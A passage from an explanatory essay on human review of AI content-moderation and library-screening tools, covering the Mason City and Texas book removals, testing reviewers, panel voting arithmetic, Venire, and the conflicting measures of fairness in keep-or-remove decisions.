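Ben Green thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He argues that the policies also make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. Agencies and suppliers then escape accountability, and the reviewer becomes Elish's crumple zone.

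Green would require an agency to justify using a tool at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

Much of the evidence behind this pessimism concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge cannot see the future either, and so has little to check the algorithm's output against. Marlford's officer has the comment and the rule on the same screen, and the answer does not depend on future events. Human review is therefore more likely to work in moderation than in most of the cases that worry Green. But this is only a reason to expect that review can work, and Green is right that the council should show that it does.

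### Nineteen books in Mason City

In the summer of 2023, the school district of Mason City, Iowa, removed 19 library books after asking ChatGPT about them. A state law signed on 26 May banned school library books that describe sex acts. The ban took effect on 1 July, and staff who knowingly broke it would face discipline from January 2024.

According to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, administrators began with a master list of commonly challenged books and crossed out those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title that the district's libraries held, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act" and removed it if the answer was yes. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that the assistant superintendent entered about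 50 titles and ChatGPT answered yes for 19. The district put those books, including *Beloved*, *The Color Purple* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, into storage.

Staff did check the list. The assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, was a former English teacher who had read and taught some of the books. The teacher librarian looked at the final 19 books and found none surprising. The superintendent, Pat Hamilton, compared the list with BookLooks, a website run by parents who review books. The district's policy provides a committee for challenged books, but nobody convened it because no parent had challenged any.

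Two of the five conditions were more or less met. The administrators had the authority to keep a book even when the answer was yes, and they knew the wording of the rule, although the state had given them no guidance on applying it.

They said they had no time to read the books before term began, but the penalties did not start until January. If a novel takes six hours, reading all 19 would have taken 114 hours, which several staff could have shared over the autumn. Exman told Popular Science that the district had "more important things to do", so the shortage of time was at least partly a choice.

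A worse problem was that none of these checks involved opening the book to find the passage. ChatGPT received only a title, so its answer depended on whatever it had learned about the book in training. Exman remembered some of the books, and BookLooks offered other people's opinions of them. The law also threatened staff who kept a forbidden book but not staff who removed an allowed one. Hamilton said the district removed the 19 books so that teachers could feel protected.

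ChatGPT's answers were also unstable. When Popular Science asked about explicit or sexual scenes, ChatGPT put only four of the 19 books in that category, but the question was worded differently from the district's, so this is a poor test of the district's results. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books* (Hagy, 2023) describes a fairer test, in which the news site Insider asked ChatGPT the district's question three times and got contradictory answers.

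Even so, a better review might not have saved many books. The education news site K-12 Dive, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that ChatGPT misidentified three titles. The Brennan Center is a legal institute that opposes using AI for this purpose. If that count is right, the other 16 did fall under the law, and Hamilton pointed out that no committee could have kept them for their educational value, so the fault in those cases was in the law. Human review is meant to catch mistakes like the other three, but three people looked at the list and missed them.

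### AI in school libraries since then

AI screening has since spread, particularly in Texas, where the law SB 13 has barred "indecent" and "profane" material from school libraries since September 2025. *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) reports that the Katy, Leander and New Braunfels school districts all confirmed using AI tools to find books that may break the rules. In the Pearland district, ChatGPT flagged 57 books, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies* (beSpacific, *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*). PEN America says Leander reportedly removed 40 books, including *To Kill a Mockingbird*, after an AI program assessed its collection for "DEI content".

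The New Braunfels school district closed its middle and high school libraries in October 2025 to review the collection, then reopened them after an outcry. K-12 Dive reports that a district log obtained by campaigners shows about 1,500 books removed, restricted or moved to older age groups since June. The district had reviewed or planned to review over 3,000 books with AI. Reading that many at six hours each would take 18,000 hours, roughly ten years of one person's work, so the district does lack the time to read them all.

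Some Texas districts pay a company called Bookmarked to flag books. It works with at least 150 districts in the state and charges $2 to $3 per student a year. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the software only does the research and that educators decide. But the version then in use compared titles with online criticism and with lists of books banned elsewhere, without examining what was in the books. Wandler described some of this data as "hearsay". The company planned a later version that would flag books by their content.

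A staff member who receives such a flag learns that other people have objected to the book, which is weak evidence that it breaks the law. If the district removes the book anyway, its decision is added to the lists, and the next district gets a stronger-looking flag. Ten districts may then appear to agree when at most one has read the book. PEN America calls this "a snowball effect" (quoted in Alaska Native News, *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000*, 2026). Mason City's method had the same weakness, since it began with a list of books already challenged elsewhere.

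PEN America's report of October 2026 counted 11,982 bans affecting 7,370 works in the 2025–26 school year, its highest total in five years of counting. According to the Free Speech Center's *PEN America* (2026), PEN America also found that administrators were relying increasingly on AI. Texas accounted for 8,193 of the bans (Ardary, 2026, *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says*), or 68%. The American Library Association reported only about 5,600 for the previous year, partly because it excludes temporary removals, which PEN America includes. Neither total separates out removals that began with an AI recommendation, and SB 13 would probably have caused a surge in Texas without any AI.

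The ALA objects that a chatbot's answer depends on who wrote the question. In *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, Stroshane (2026) took titles from a mainly AI-generated list of 2,266 books that the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used to threaten districts' funding. She asked ChatGPT to summarise each book's educational merits, and it readily did. Stroshane treats this as a rebuttal of the list, but a request for merits is also a leading question, and a chatbot would probably find some in almost any book. Still, the experiment shows that staff need to see the question as well as the answer.

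Stroshane's practical advice is better than the experiment. The ALA recommends against using AI to review challenged books. If a district does so anyway, it could let the tool clear books quickly, but any book in which the tool finds no merit should go to a committee of educators and librarians who have the full text. People would then review the cases where a mistake would take a book away from readers. Librarians do not have to read every book themselves. According to Price, books in Texas school libraries must have at least two reviews from accredited journals, which give a reviewer much more to go on than a title and a "yes" from the tool.

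### How to test a review

The easiest test is to check the time stamps in the council's records. If the officer cleared a week's 17 flags in 40 seconds, something is clearly wrong, even without a statistical analysis.

Councils can also count how often staff override the tool. At Marlford, an officer who made no mistakes would reject the 475 false flags and confirm the rest, giving an override rate of 54%. An officer who confirmed 30% of the false flags but made no other mistakes would have a rate of 38%. That rate seems to show independent judgement, but the officer would still have made 142 wrongful removals.

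A low override rate can mean a good tool or an inattentive reviewer. If Marlford bought a tool with only one wrong flag in ten, a careful officer would override 10% of its recommendations, but a careless officer using the present tool might do the same. Even the ideal rate is weak evidence of careful review, because someone who rejected 54% of flags at random would match the perfect officer's rate while wrongly removing about 217 acceptable comments and leaving up about 217 abusive ones. The rate is most useful for noticing changes, such as a fall from 50% to 15% in the month when the officer took on a second job.

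The manager can check whether decisions are right by planting cases with known answers. Two experienced colleagues agree on the correct decision for each of a set of realistic comments, and the manager adds these to the queue with recommendations, some of which are wrong. Small sets are misleading because an officer who accepts 30% of false flags still has about a one in six chance of getting five planted ones all right (0.7⁵ = 0.17). With 20, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Even 20 cases give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the officer gets six wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

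Planted cases also have to be easy enough for the colleagues to agree on, so they test whether the officer is paying attention, not how well the officer judges doubtful comments. An officer who spots one will probably read more carefully for a while. If the manager uses the scores for discipline, staff may start choosing whichever decision seems least likely to get them in trouble, and the test will undermine the condition that officers can override the AI without penalty.

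Another option is to check real decisions afterwards. A bill before the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed quarterly state audits of at least 5% of the library materials submitted for AI review. For Marlford, 5% of the flags would be about 44 comments a year, which a colleague could reread in an afternoon. The audit is independent only if the colleague cannot see the tool's advice or the officer's decision.

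The most direct way to measure the tool's influence is to have officers record a judgment before they see its advice. If an officer first chose "keep" and switched to "remove" after seeing the score, the advice changed the decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this kind of design with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making people think before accepting the advice reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Staff may also dislike the extra step.

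At Marlford, hiding the score would not be enough, because every comment in the queue has been flagged and the officer therefore knows the recommendation before reading it. To make the first judgment blind, the council would have to mix in unflagged comments. Adding 875 of them, chosen at random, would make up half the queue and take about 15 more hours a year at one minute each. These would also include nine or ten of the 100 misses that no officer currently sees. The council could save time by doing this for only one month a year.

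### Tired staff and staff who are not there

A council might reasonably ask whether the tool would do better alone, since keeping a reviewer attentive takes so much effort. Unlike software, reviewers get bored, and two of Marlford's staff disagreed about the bus comment. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

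Whether an officer's review improves on the tool alone depends on the tool and the content. At Marlford, the tool alone would wrongly remove 475 comments. An officer who wrongly approved 30% of those removals would cut the number to 142, so even mediocre review is a large improvement. On a site where half of all comments break the rules, the same tool would produce 4,000 correct flags and only 250 false ones. A tired officer who mistakenly restored one in ten of the correctly flagged comments would leave 400 abusive comments up and could save at most 250 acceptable ones. If the two errors mattered equally, that site would be better off without the officer.

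Consistency is a weaker argument than it sounds, because a tool that flags "kill" as violence makes the same mistake about every resident who uses the word. Language models are also not always consistent, as Insider found when it repeated Mason City's question.

A middle course is for people to decide in advance where to trust the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* tested this on content moderation with 240 online workers, who looked at a model's predictions and wrote keyword rules for the comments where it seemed reliable. The model could act only on comments that matched a rule, and a larger share of its flags were right than when it worked alone. When the model had been trained on the same community's comments, the combination also beat keyword rules without a model. When it had been trained on different comments, the rules still improved it, but keywords alone did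 better. Marlford is in the second position because it has no classifier trained on its own residents' comments. The workers were not professional moderators, and the study treats decisions about single comments as low-stakes, which a public body consulting its residents cannot always do.

A more practical objection is that agencies no longer have the staff for human review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because cuts had left the agency without the people and contract support for it. Rojas was speaking about AI tasks in general, not content moderation. He also attached conditions, including minimal privileges for AI agents, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks.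 At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and said that an agency remains responsible for the consequences of what it hands over.

The cost of review has to be worked out for each task before this objection can be judged. Marlford gets three or four flags on a working day, so spending five minutes on each would take 15 to 20 minutes a day, which a council that can run a consultation can spare. NHS England receives roughly 100,000 patient reviews a year. Reading them all would take about 1,670 hours at a minute each, or one full-time post, and five posts at five minutes each. A health service may decide that the money is better spent on patients. But a reviewer with 20 seconds for each item mostly just gives people someone to blame, so the service should then say that the tool decides and pay for an appeal route that people will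 actually use.

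## How borderline cases are decided by a group

Even with plenty of time, two equally careful officers will decide some comments differently. One of Marlford's staff removed the "parasites" comment and another restored it, and neither was careless. A council can leave such cases to whoever opens the queue, or it can give them to several people. Group review takes more staff time, so the council first has to work out which comments need it.

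### Three kinds of doubt

A case can be borderline because the tool's output is uncertain, the rule is unclear, or competent staff disagree. Three more comments from Marlford's page show the difference.

The comment "Another route shot dead. Slow clap, lads" scores 0.71, barely above the threshold, perhaps because "shot dead" often appears in threats and "slow clap" does not. Any officer can see that "shot dead" refers to a bus route and will decide within seconds to keep the comment.

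The comment "The head of transport is a clown" scores 0.93. Marlford forbids abuse of identifiable people, but its rule leaves unclear whether a job title identifies the person who holds the job. Someone has to decide what the rule means, because rereading the comment will not settle the question. That decision will affect every later comment about the head of transport or the chief executive.

The comment "Councillor Hale would sell her own mother's bus pass" scores only 0.35, so staff see it only because a reader reports it. It names her, and both officers who read it know the rule. One thinks a politician has to put up with jokes about her greed. The other thinks the comment is a personal insult and the mention of a bus pass is incidental. They disagree about how to weigh the freedom to criticise against respect for the person.

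Only the first comment's score gave a warning. A score close to the threshold can show that the tool's recommendation is uncertain, if someone has checked the scores against known answers. Scores don't measure gaps in Marlford's rule or what its officers value, so a case can be borderline even when its score is far from the threshold.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, took 1,000 English comments from a hate speech collection that preserves each person's rating and tested ways to pick out the quarter on which people disagreed most. A language model's stated confidence was a weak signal. Given one highly disputed comment and one other, it would identify the disputed one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method reached 72%. It gives five copies of a model different viewpoints, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compares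 their decisions and reasons.

Agreement among the copies was not a reliable sign that people would agree, either. On 41 comments, at least four of the five copies reached the same decision for similar reasons, yet human disagreement averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.34 where the copies agreed for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that comments on which the copies agree for similar reasons could be decided automatically, but their own figures are evidence against this, though they come from very few comments. Their method also cannot show why people disagree, because a clash of values and a lack of context can produce the same pattern.

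### How often moderators disagree

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. Almost half of the disputes involved a bot, and some of those were simple keyword mistakes. For example, a filter for racist terms removed a joke about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", and a person put it back.

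Trolling accounted for about 10% of disputed cases and 5% of the others, probably because a troll's intent is difficult to read. Llama 70B, the best of six language models tested, had a macro-F1 of 61% on cases that people had decided without a dispute and about 51% on cases where people had disagreed, which is little better than tossing a coin. Newer models may do better, but Alipour and colleagues counted the last moderator's action as the correct answer, and even an excellent model cannot predict who will act last when a team is evenly split.

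Moderators probably disagree more often than one time in seven, since most comments get only one moderator's decision. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier audit in which pairs of moderators reviewed the same comments and disagreed on 23% of them.

### Venire

Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to find these hidden disagreements and send them to a panel. They built it for volunteer moderators on Reddit, not for public agencies, and no community was using it when they published.

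Venire's model learns from a community's moderation log, which records each comment, the decision and the moderator who made it. A log rarely contains two decisions on the same comment, so the model cannot learn directly from disagreements and instead learns how each moderator tends to decide. During training, it receives each comment with a code for the moderator and adjusts its weights to predict that moderator's decision. For a new comment, it predicts each team member's decision separately. If it predicts that 60% would remove the comment and 40% would keep it, the chance that two moderators picked at random would differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, just below the maximum of 50%.

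A moderator can look at these predictions and then decide alone or start a panel. If the moderator decides alone, a pop-up recommends a panel when the model predicts that neither decision would win the support of 70% of the team, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision just made. A comment that goes to a panel stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators cannot see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

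To test the model, Koshy and colleagues ran simulations on comments that several people had already rated. They treated one person's rating as the first decision and counted the final decision as right if it matched the majority of all the raters. On a large public dataset of comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to panels was almost as good as sending all of them. The second simulation was closer to real moderation. Paid online workers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, and each comment in the training data had only one decision. About 60% of cases had to go to panels to get the same benefit. The model's predictions of whether a comment would divide people were correct 62% of the time, about as often as the workers' predictions.

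Panels improved consistency most when the model selected cases in which the first decision conflicted with the majority it predicted. Selecting the most divided cases did not seem to help on the toxicity comments, because another vote on an evenly split question is almost as likely to go one way as the other. Panels are therefore good at correcting a moderator who disagrees with most of the team, but much less useful when the team is split.

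Six moderators from other communities then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five let the predictions influence whether they started one. Three said the predictions did not sway their own view of a comment. Venire is meant to bring in more human judgement, but one moderator described automation bias, saying that when they were unsure and the prediction seemed certain, they would "probably just go with what the model predicts".

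Marlford does not have the data to copy Venire. The model in the trial was trained on 3,369 decisions. Marlford would take nearly four years to receive that many flags, and its log contains only one officer's decisions on them. A large health service with dozens of moderators might have enough data, but it should plan for panels on 60% of cases rather than 30%.

### The arithmetic of panels

Suppose each reviewer is right about 70% of borderline cases and their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

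0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or 78%. The same calculation for five reviewers gives 84%. The gain depends on each reviewer being right more often than not. If a comment is so misleading that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a panel of three has a 35% chance.

In practice people tend to find the same cases difficult. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 2,442 people's judgements of the emotions portrayed in short clips. Three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. If Marlford's reviewers followed the same pattern, all three would be wrong about 7% of the time instead of 2.7%.

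This can get worse when all the reviewers see the same AI advice. Suppose the tool's recommendation misleads reviewers in one case out of five, and each reviewer is right 30% of the time in those cases and 80% of the time in the rest. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a panel of three is now right 76% of the time and a panel of five 79%. No panel of any size reaches 81%, because extra members mostly add votes for the wrong answer in the misleading cases.

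*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If *γ* is the correlation between two members' errors, a panel of *n* members is worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*]

independent members. In the example *γ* is about 0.19, so five reviewers are worth 2.8 independent ones. Adding more people can never make the panel worth more than 1/*γ*, or about five.

Colleagues' votes can have a similar effect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* also examined a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see one another's forecasts. Teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so seeing the forecasts may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that Marlford can safely train its reviewers together if it collects their votes separately.

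AI advice does not always lead people to make the same mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans, then calculated how groups of three would have done by majority vote. Without AI, the novices were right 67.8% of the time alone and 70.5% by majority, when independent errors would have given a majority 75.6%. With AI advice during the task, they were right 75.5% of the time alone and 82.6% by majority, 2.3 points below the figure for independent errors. When novices had the AI only during training, the shortfall was slightly larger than with no AI at all. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so it probably corrected mistakes that many novices would otherwise have shared. Marlford's tool is wrong on 54% of the comments it flags, so showing its label to a panel is more likely to introduce a shared mistake than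 to correct one.

All these calculations assume that there is a right answer. Doctors can find out whether a patient had cancer, but no later test will show whether the joke about Councillor Hale was abuse. If reviewers disagree about how much insult a politician should bear, it means nothing to say that each is right 70% of the time. Koshy and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the right answer as whatever most raters chose, so their results measure consistency. Consistency matters because two residents who make the same joke should get the same decision. But a majority vote about values only shows what most of the panel prefers, which depends on who is on it.

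### A procedure for Marlford

Marlford could form a panel of its communications officer, a council librarian and a moderator from a neighbouring council. The colleague who hears appeals would stay off the panel, so that residents could still appeal to someone who had not already judged the case.

Any member of staff who handles a comment should be able to refer it to the group before anyone complains, unlike in Mason City, where the book committee waited for a complaint. Some referrals should also be automatic, since two of the moderators interviewed about Venire doubted that people would recognise their own questionable decisions. The keyword rules in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* suggest a simple way to do this without a model like Venire's. The manager would list in advance the kinds of comment that no officer should decide alone, such as insults aimed at a job title.

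Under that rule, "The head of transport is a clown" goes to the panel. Each member receives the comment, the page it appeared on, the rule and any earlier decisions on similar comments, but not the tool's score or recommendation. Before seeing anyone else's vote, each member writes "keep" or "remove", a one-sentence reason, and whether they feel sure.

The panel's next step depends on whether its members feel sure. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured individuals' uncertainty about a comment separately from their disagreement with one another. Extra context reduced individual uncertainty by 26% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. Guidelines that came out of discussion reduced disagreement by 11% for the most disputed tenth. Adding context to every comment slightly increased disagreement, so it makes sense to look for more context only when members are unsure. In the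 "parasites" case, the officer could have asked the resident whom she meant.

If members are sure but disagree, they should talk for ten minutes and vote again. Koshy and colleagues warn that a voting system could reduce discussion in a team. However, people may give way to whoever is most senior during a discussion. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but deference to seniority could produce the same pattern. Marlford should record the votes before and after the discussion so that the manager can see whether members keep changing their votes to agree with the same person.

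The council also has to decide how many votes a removal needs. If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote would wrongly remove 22% of the acceptable comments they consider. Requiring all three votes would reduce that to about 3%, but would leave up 66% of the comments that break the rules. A public body that must justify every removal might reasonably accept that trade-off for a mild insult, but it should not for a possible threat.

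After the panel votes, one member writes the reason, including the minority's view, and the manager signs it. Otherwise the panel could create the problem of many hands on a small scale, and a resident who asked who removed her comment would be told only that "the panel decided". The manager answers for choosing the members, giving them enough time and explaining the result. Each member's vote is recorded under their name, so they still answer for how they voted.

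The panel also records its decision and the reason for it in a log of precedents. In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people decided new cases by comparing them with past ones. This made decisions significantly more accurate in four of the five groups studied, with gains of 16 to 23 percentage points for decisions made by people rather than language models. A precedent is of little use without a reason, and moderators often leave reasons out. In the Reddit logs, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments had a reason that the researchers could interpret. Precedents can also pass an old mistake on to every new panel member, so the panel must be free to overrule a precedent if it explains why.

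The clown comment also exposed a gap in the rule. If the panel decides that a job title held by only one person identifies that person, it has in effect written a new rule. The manager should draft the wording, the senior official should approve it, and the council should publish it before officers apply it to new comments. The clown comment should stay up because its author could not have known about the new rule.

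### Library committees and Meta's Oversight Board

American school libraries have used a similar procedure for decades. Typically, a parent objects to a book in writing, and a reconsideration committee of librarians, teachers, administrators and parents reads the whole book and writes a recommendation. The American Library Association advises keeping the book available during the review. An elected school board usually makes the final decision, which can be a weakness.

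In 1976 the school board of Island Trees, New York, asked four parents and four members of staff to review 11 books. The committee recommended keeping five, removing two and allowing one with parental approval. It could not agree on two others and took no position on the last. The board then removed nine of the 11 and gave no reasons for rejecting the committee's advice. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), but the justices could not form a majority on when the Constitution allows a school board to remove books. If Marlford's manager could overrule the panel, they should have to give a written reason and be personally accountable for the decision.

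Meta's Oversight Board has more power over individual cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the board through a trust. The board chooses a small number of cases from those that users and the company send it. A panel of members considers each case, and the full board reviews the draft decision before publication. The decision is binding on Meta for the post in question, but Meta only has to respond publicly to recommendations about its rules. Marlford's procedure likewise lets the panel decide the comment and leaves rule changes to a senior official. But the Oversight Board does not reveal which members sat on a case. This protects them from pressure, but it would be hard to defend in a council, where residents need to know who used public power over them.

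If a US agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked for it can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, where senior officials from several departments vote. This takes the decision away from the agency that wanted to keep the document secret. Marlford's member from the neighbouring council has a similar role in a case like Councillor Hale's, because that member does not work for her council.

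### Delay, cost and who sits on the panel

Classification appeals can take years, and an ordinary Oversight Board case can take about three months. Most consultations would end before either process finished. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that after three days a decision on a post "doesn't really even matter anymore". Marlford could give its panel two working days to decide. If the panel had not decided by then, an ordinary comment would stay up by default.

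The staff time needed depends on how many cases the panel gets. If one flag in seven were borderline, the panel would get 125 cases a year. Three people spending ten minutes each per case would need about 63 hours a year combined, or a little over an hour a week. Sending all 875 flags to the panel would take about 438 hours, and sending 60%, as in Venire's harder test, would take about 263.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a time-saving method in which a person and a machine decide independently and the case ends if they agree. This would save less time at Marlford than elsewhere, because even a perfect officer would disagree with more than half of the tool's flags. The council could instead ask two people to vote and bring in a third only if they differ, as Koshy and colleagues did in their simulations. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If the reviewers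 are independent and each right 70% of the time, the first two would agree in 58% of cases, so the 125 cases would take about 50 hours. If removal needs all three votes, two votes to remove would not settle a case, but the panel could still stop at the first vote to keep.

A quick and inexpensive panel could still be unrepresentative. All three of Marlford's members work for councils, and they may be quicker than a resident to see "clown" as abuse. Adding two more officials would probably not change that. The council could give one seat to a resident chosen by lot, who would receive some training and see cases with private details blacked out. One resident cannot represent a whole town, and under majority voting the two officials could always outvote the resident. If removal required all three votes, the resident could block it.

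## What fairness means in keep-or-remove decisions

A panel can only vote on the comments that reach it, and Marlford's tool sends it a disproportionate share of some residents' acceptable comments. Suppose group B consists of people whose written English is furthest from the standard, because they use a local dialect or learned English as adults, and group A is everyone else. Of the 9,500 acceptable comments in a year, group A writes 8,500 and group B writes 1,000. The tool wrongly flags 340 of group A's acceptable comments (4%) and 135 of group B's (13.5%).

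The overall rate is still 475 out of 9,500, or 5%. It is close to group A's rate because group A writes nearly 90% of the acceptable comments. A council that checked only the overall rate could use the tool for years without noticing the gap between the groups.

### Four measures

To compare the groups on more than false flags, Marlford also needs to know how many of the 500 rule-breaking comments each group wrote. Suppose group A wrote 450 and group B wrote 50, and the tool flags 80% of each group's rule-breaking comments. For each group, let *C* be the number of correct removals, *W* the number of wrongful removals, *M* the number of rule-breaking comments that stay up and *K* the number of acceptable comments that stay up. In the table, every flag counts as a removal, as if the officer had confirmed them all.

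| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | (*C* + *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *M* + *K*) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| Wrongful-removal rate | *W* / (*W* + *K*) | 4% | 13.5% |
| Miss rate | *M* / (*M* + *C*) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision of flags | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 51% | 23% |

Equal removal rates protect each group's presence in the discussion. This measure is the easiest to check because the council doesn't have to decide which removals were right. It is also the crudest, since Marlford could equalise the two rates without helping anyone, by taking down about 790 more of group A's comments.

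Equal wrongful-removal rates protect people who followed the rules. The tool is more than three times as likely to flag an acceptable comment from a resident in group B as one from a resident in group A.

Equal precision means that a flag is equally good evidence whichever group the commenter belongs to. In Marlford, 49% of the flags on group A's comments are wrong, compared with 77% for group B. An officer who has learned how far to trust the tool from group A's comments will trust it too much on group B's.

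Equal miss rates are meant to protect the people whom abuse targets, so comparing miss rates only by comment author is misleading. The table shows a 20% miss rate for both groups of authors. But suppose 80 of the 500 rule-breaking comments attack people in group B, and the tool catches 48 of those and 352 of the other 420. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the tool misses 40% of the abuse aimed at group B and 16% of the rest. The council therefore has to compare miss rates by target as well.

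### Why the measures conflict

The gap between groups A and B is not mathematically inevitable, because they break the rules at almost the same rate (5.0% and 4.8%). A tool that interpreted group B's English as accurately as group A's would come close to satisfying all four measures.

The conflict arises when groups break the rules at different rates, as the two sides of an argument often do. Suppose 4,000 of Marlford's comments support cutting the bus route and 2% of them break the rules, while 6,000 oppose the cut and 7% break the rules, because people who are losing their bus are angrier. Suppose the tool also makes errors at the same rates on both sides, falsely flagging 5% of acceptable comments and missing 20% of those that break the rules. It then flags 260 comments from supporters, 196 of them wrongly, and 615 from opponents, 279 of them wrongly. Equal error rates therefore produce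 unequal precision, with 75% of the flags on supporters wrong, against 45% for opponents. They also produce unequal removal rates, because the tool flags 6.5% of supporters' comments but 10.3% of opponents'.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. As before, *b* is the share of a group's comments that break the rules, *c* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of acceptable comments that it falsely flags. Write *v* for precision. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 − *v*, gives

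*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*.

If two groups have the same *v* and *c* but different *b*, then *f* has to differ. To make flags on supporters as reliable as flags on opponents while still catching 80% of unacceptable comments in each group, the tool would have to falsely flag only 1.4% of supporters' acceptable comments while still falsely flagging 5% of opponents'. A polite opponent of the cut would then be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as a polite supporter, because other opponents were rude more often than other supporters.

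A perfect tool would have a false-positive rate of zero for every group, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes. It would also miss nothing, and all its flags would be right, but it would still remove 2% of one side's comments and 7% of the other's if those are the shares that break the rules. A council that removed comments by lottery would have equal removal, wrongful-removal and miss rates for both sides. The council therefore has to look at how high the error rates are, as well as whether they are equal between groups.

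Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when these rates differ, an imperfect tool with equally reliable ratings cannot also have equal error rates. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) states the conflict for decisions rather than scores, so the conflict applies equally to an officer working without a tool.

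Marlford therefore has to choose which error rates to put first. A resident who kept to the rules should not be treated worse because her neighbours were rude. That is a good reason for a public body to prioritise wrongful-removal rates for speakers and miss rates for targets. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that a group's rate falls when more people who were never at risk of an error join it. If group B posted another 1,000 harmless thank-you notes and the tool flagged none of them, its false-positive rate would halve to 6.75%, although the same 135 comments would still be flagged.

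A gap in wrongful removals can also reflect what people write about. If group B's comments more often described threats on the bus, they would be harder to judge, whoever wrote them. So a gap is a reason to investigate, first by comparing comments on the same subject, or by rewording a flagged comment in standard English to see whether the score falls.

### Speakers, subjects, viewpoints and targets

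Group B's residents lose out because of how they write, but people can also lose out because of what they mention, which side they take or who attacks them. The council will find each of these problems only by sorting the same comments differently. A comment such as "A man on the 14 shouted at me for being Muslim" is in standard English but may still be flagged for the word "Muslim". *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), a survey of research on abuse detection, cites Black activists who reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism.

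#### The older classifiers

Researchers at Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind the Perspective API, found an early case of bias in their own classifier, which gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the score to this training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier treated the word itself as a sign of abuse. The researchers measured the bias by putting many identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentence templates, which produced 77,000 sentences. Adding 4,620 harmless passages to the training data narrowed the spread of false-positive rates between terms by 29%, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary comments.

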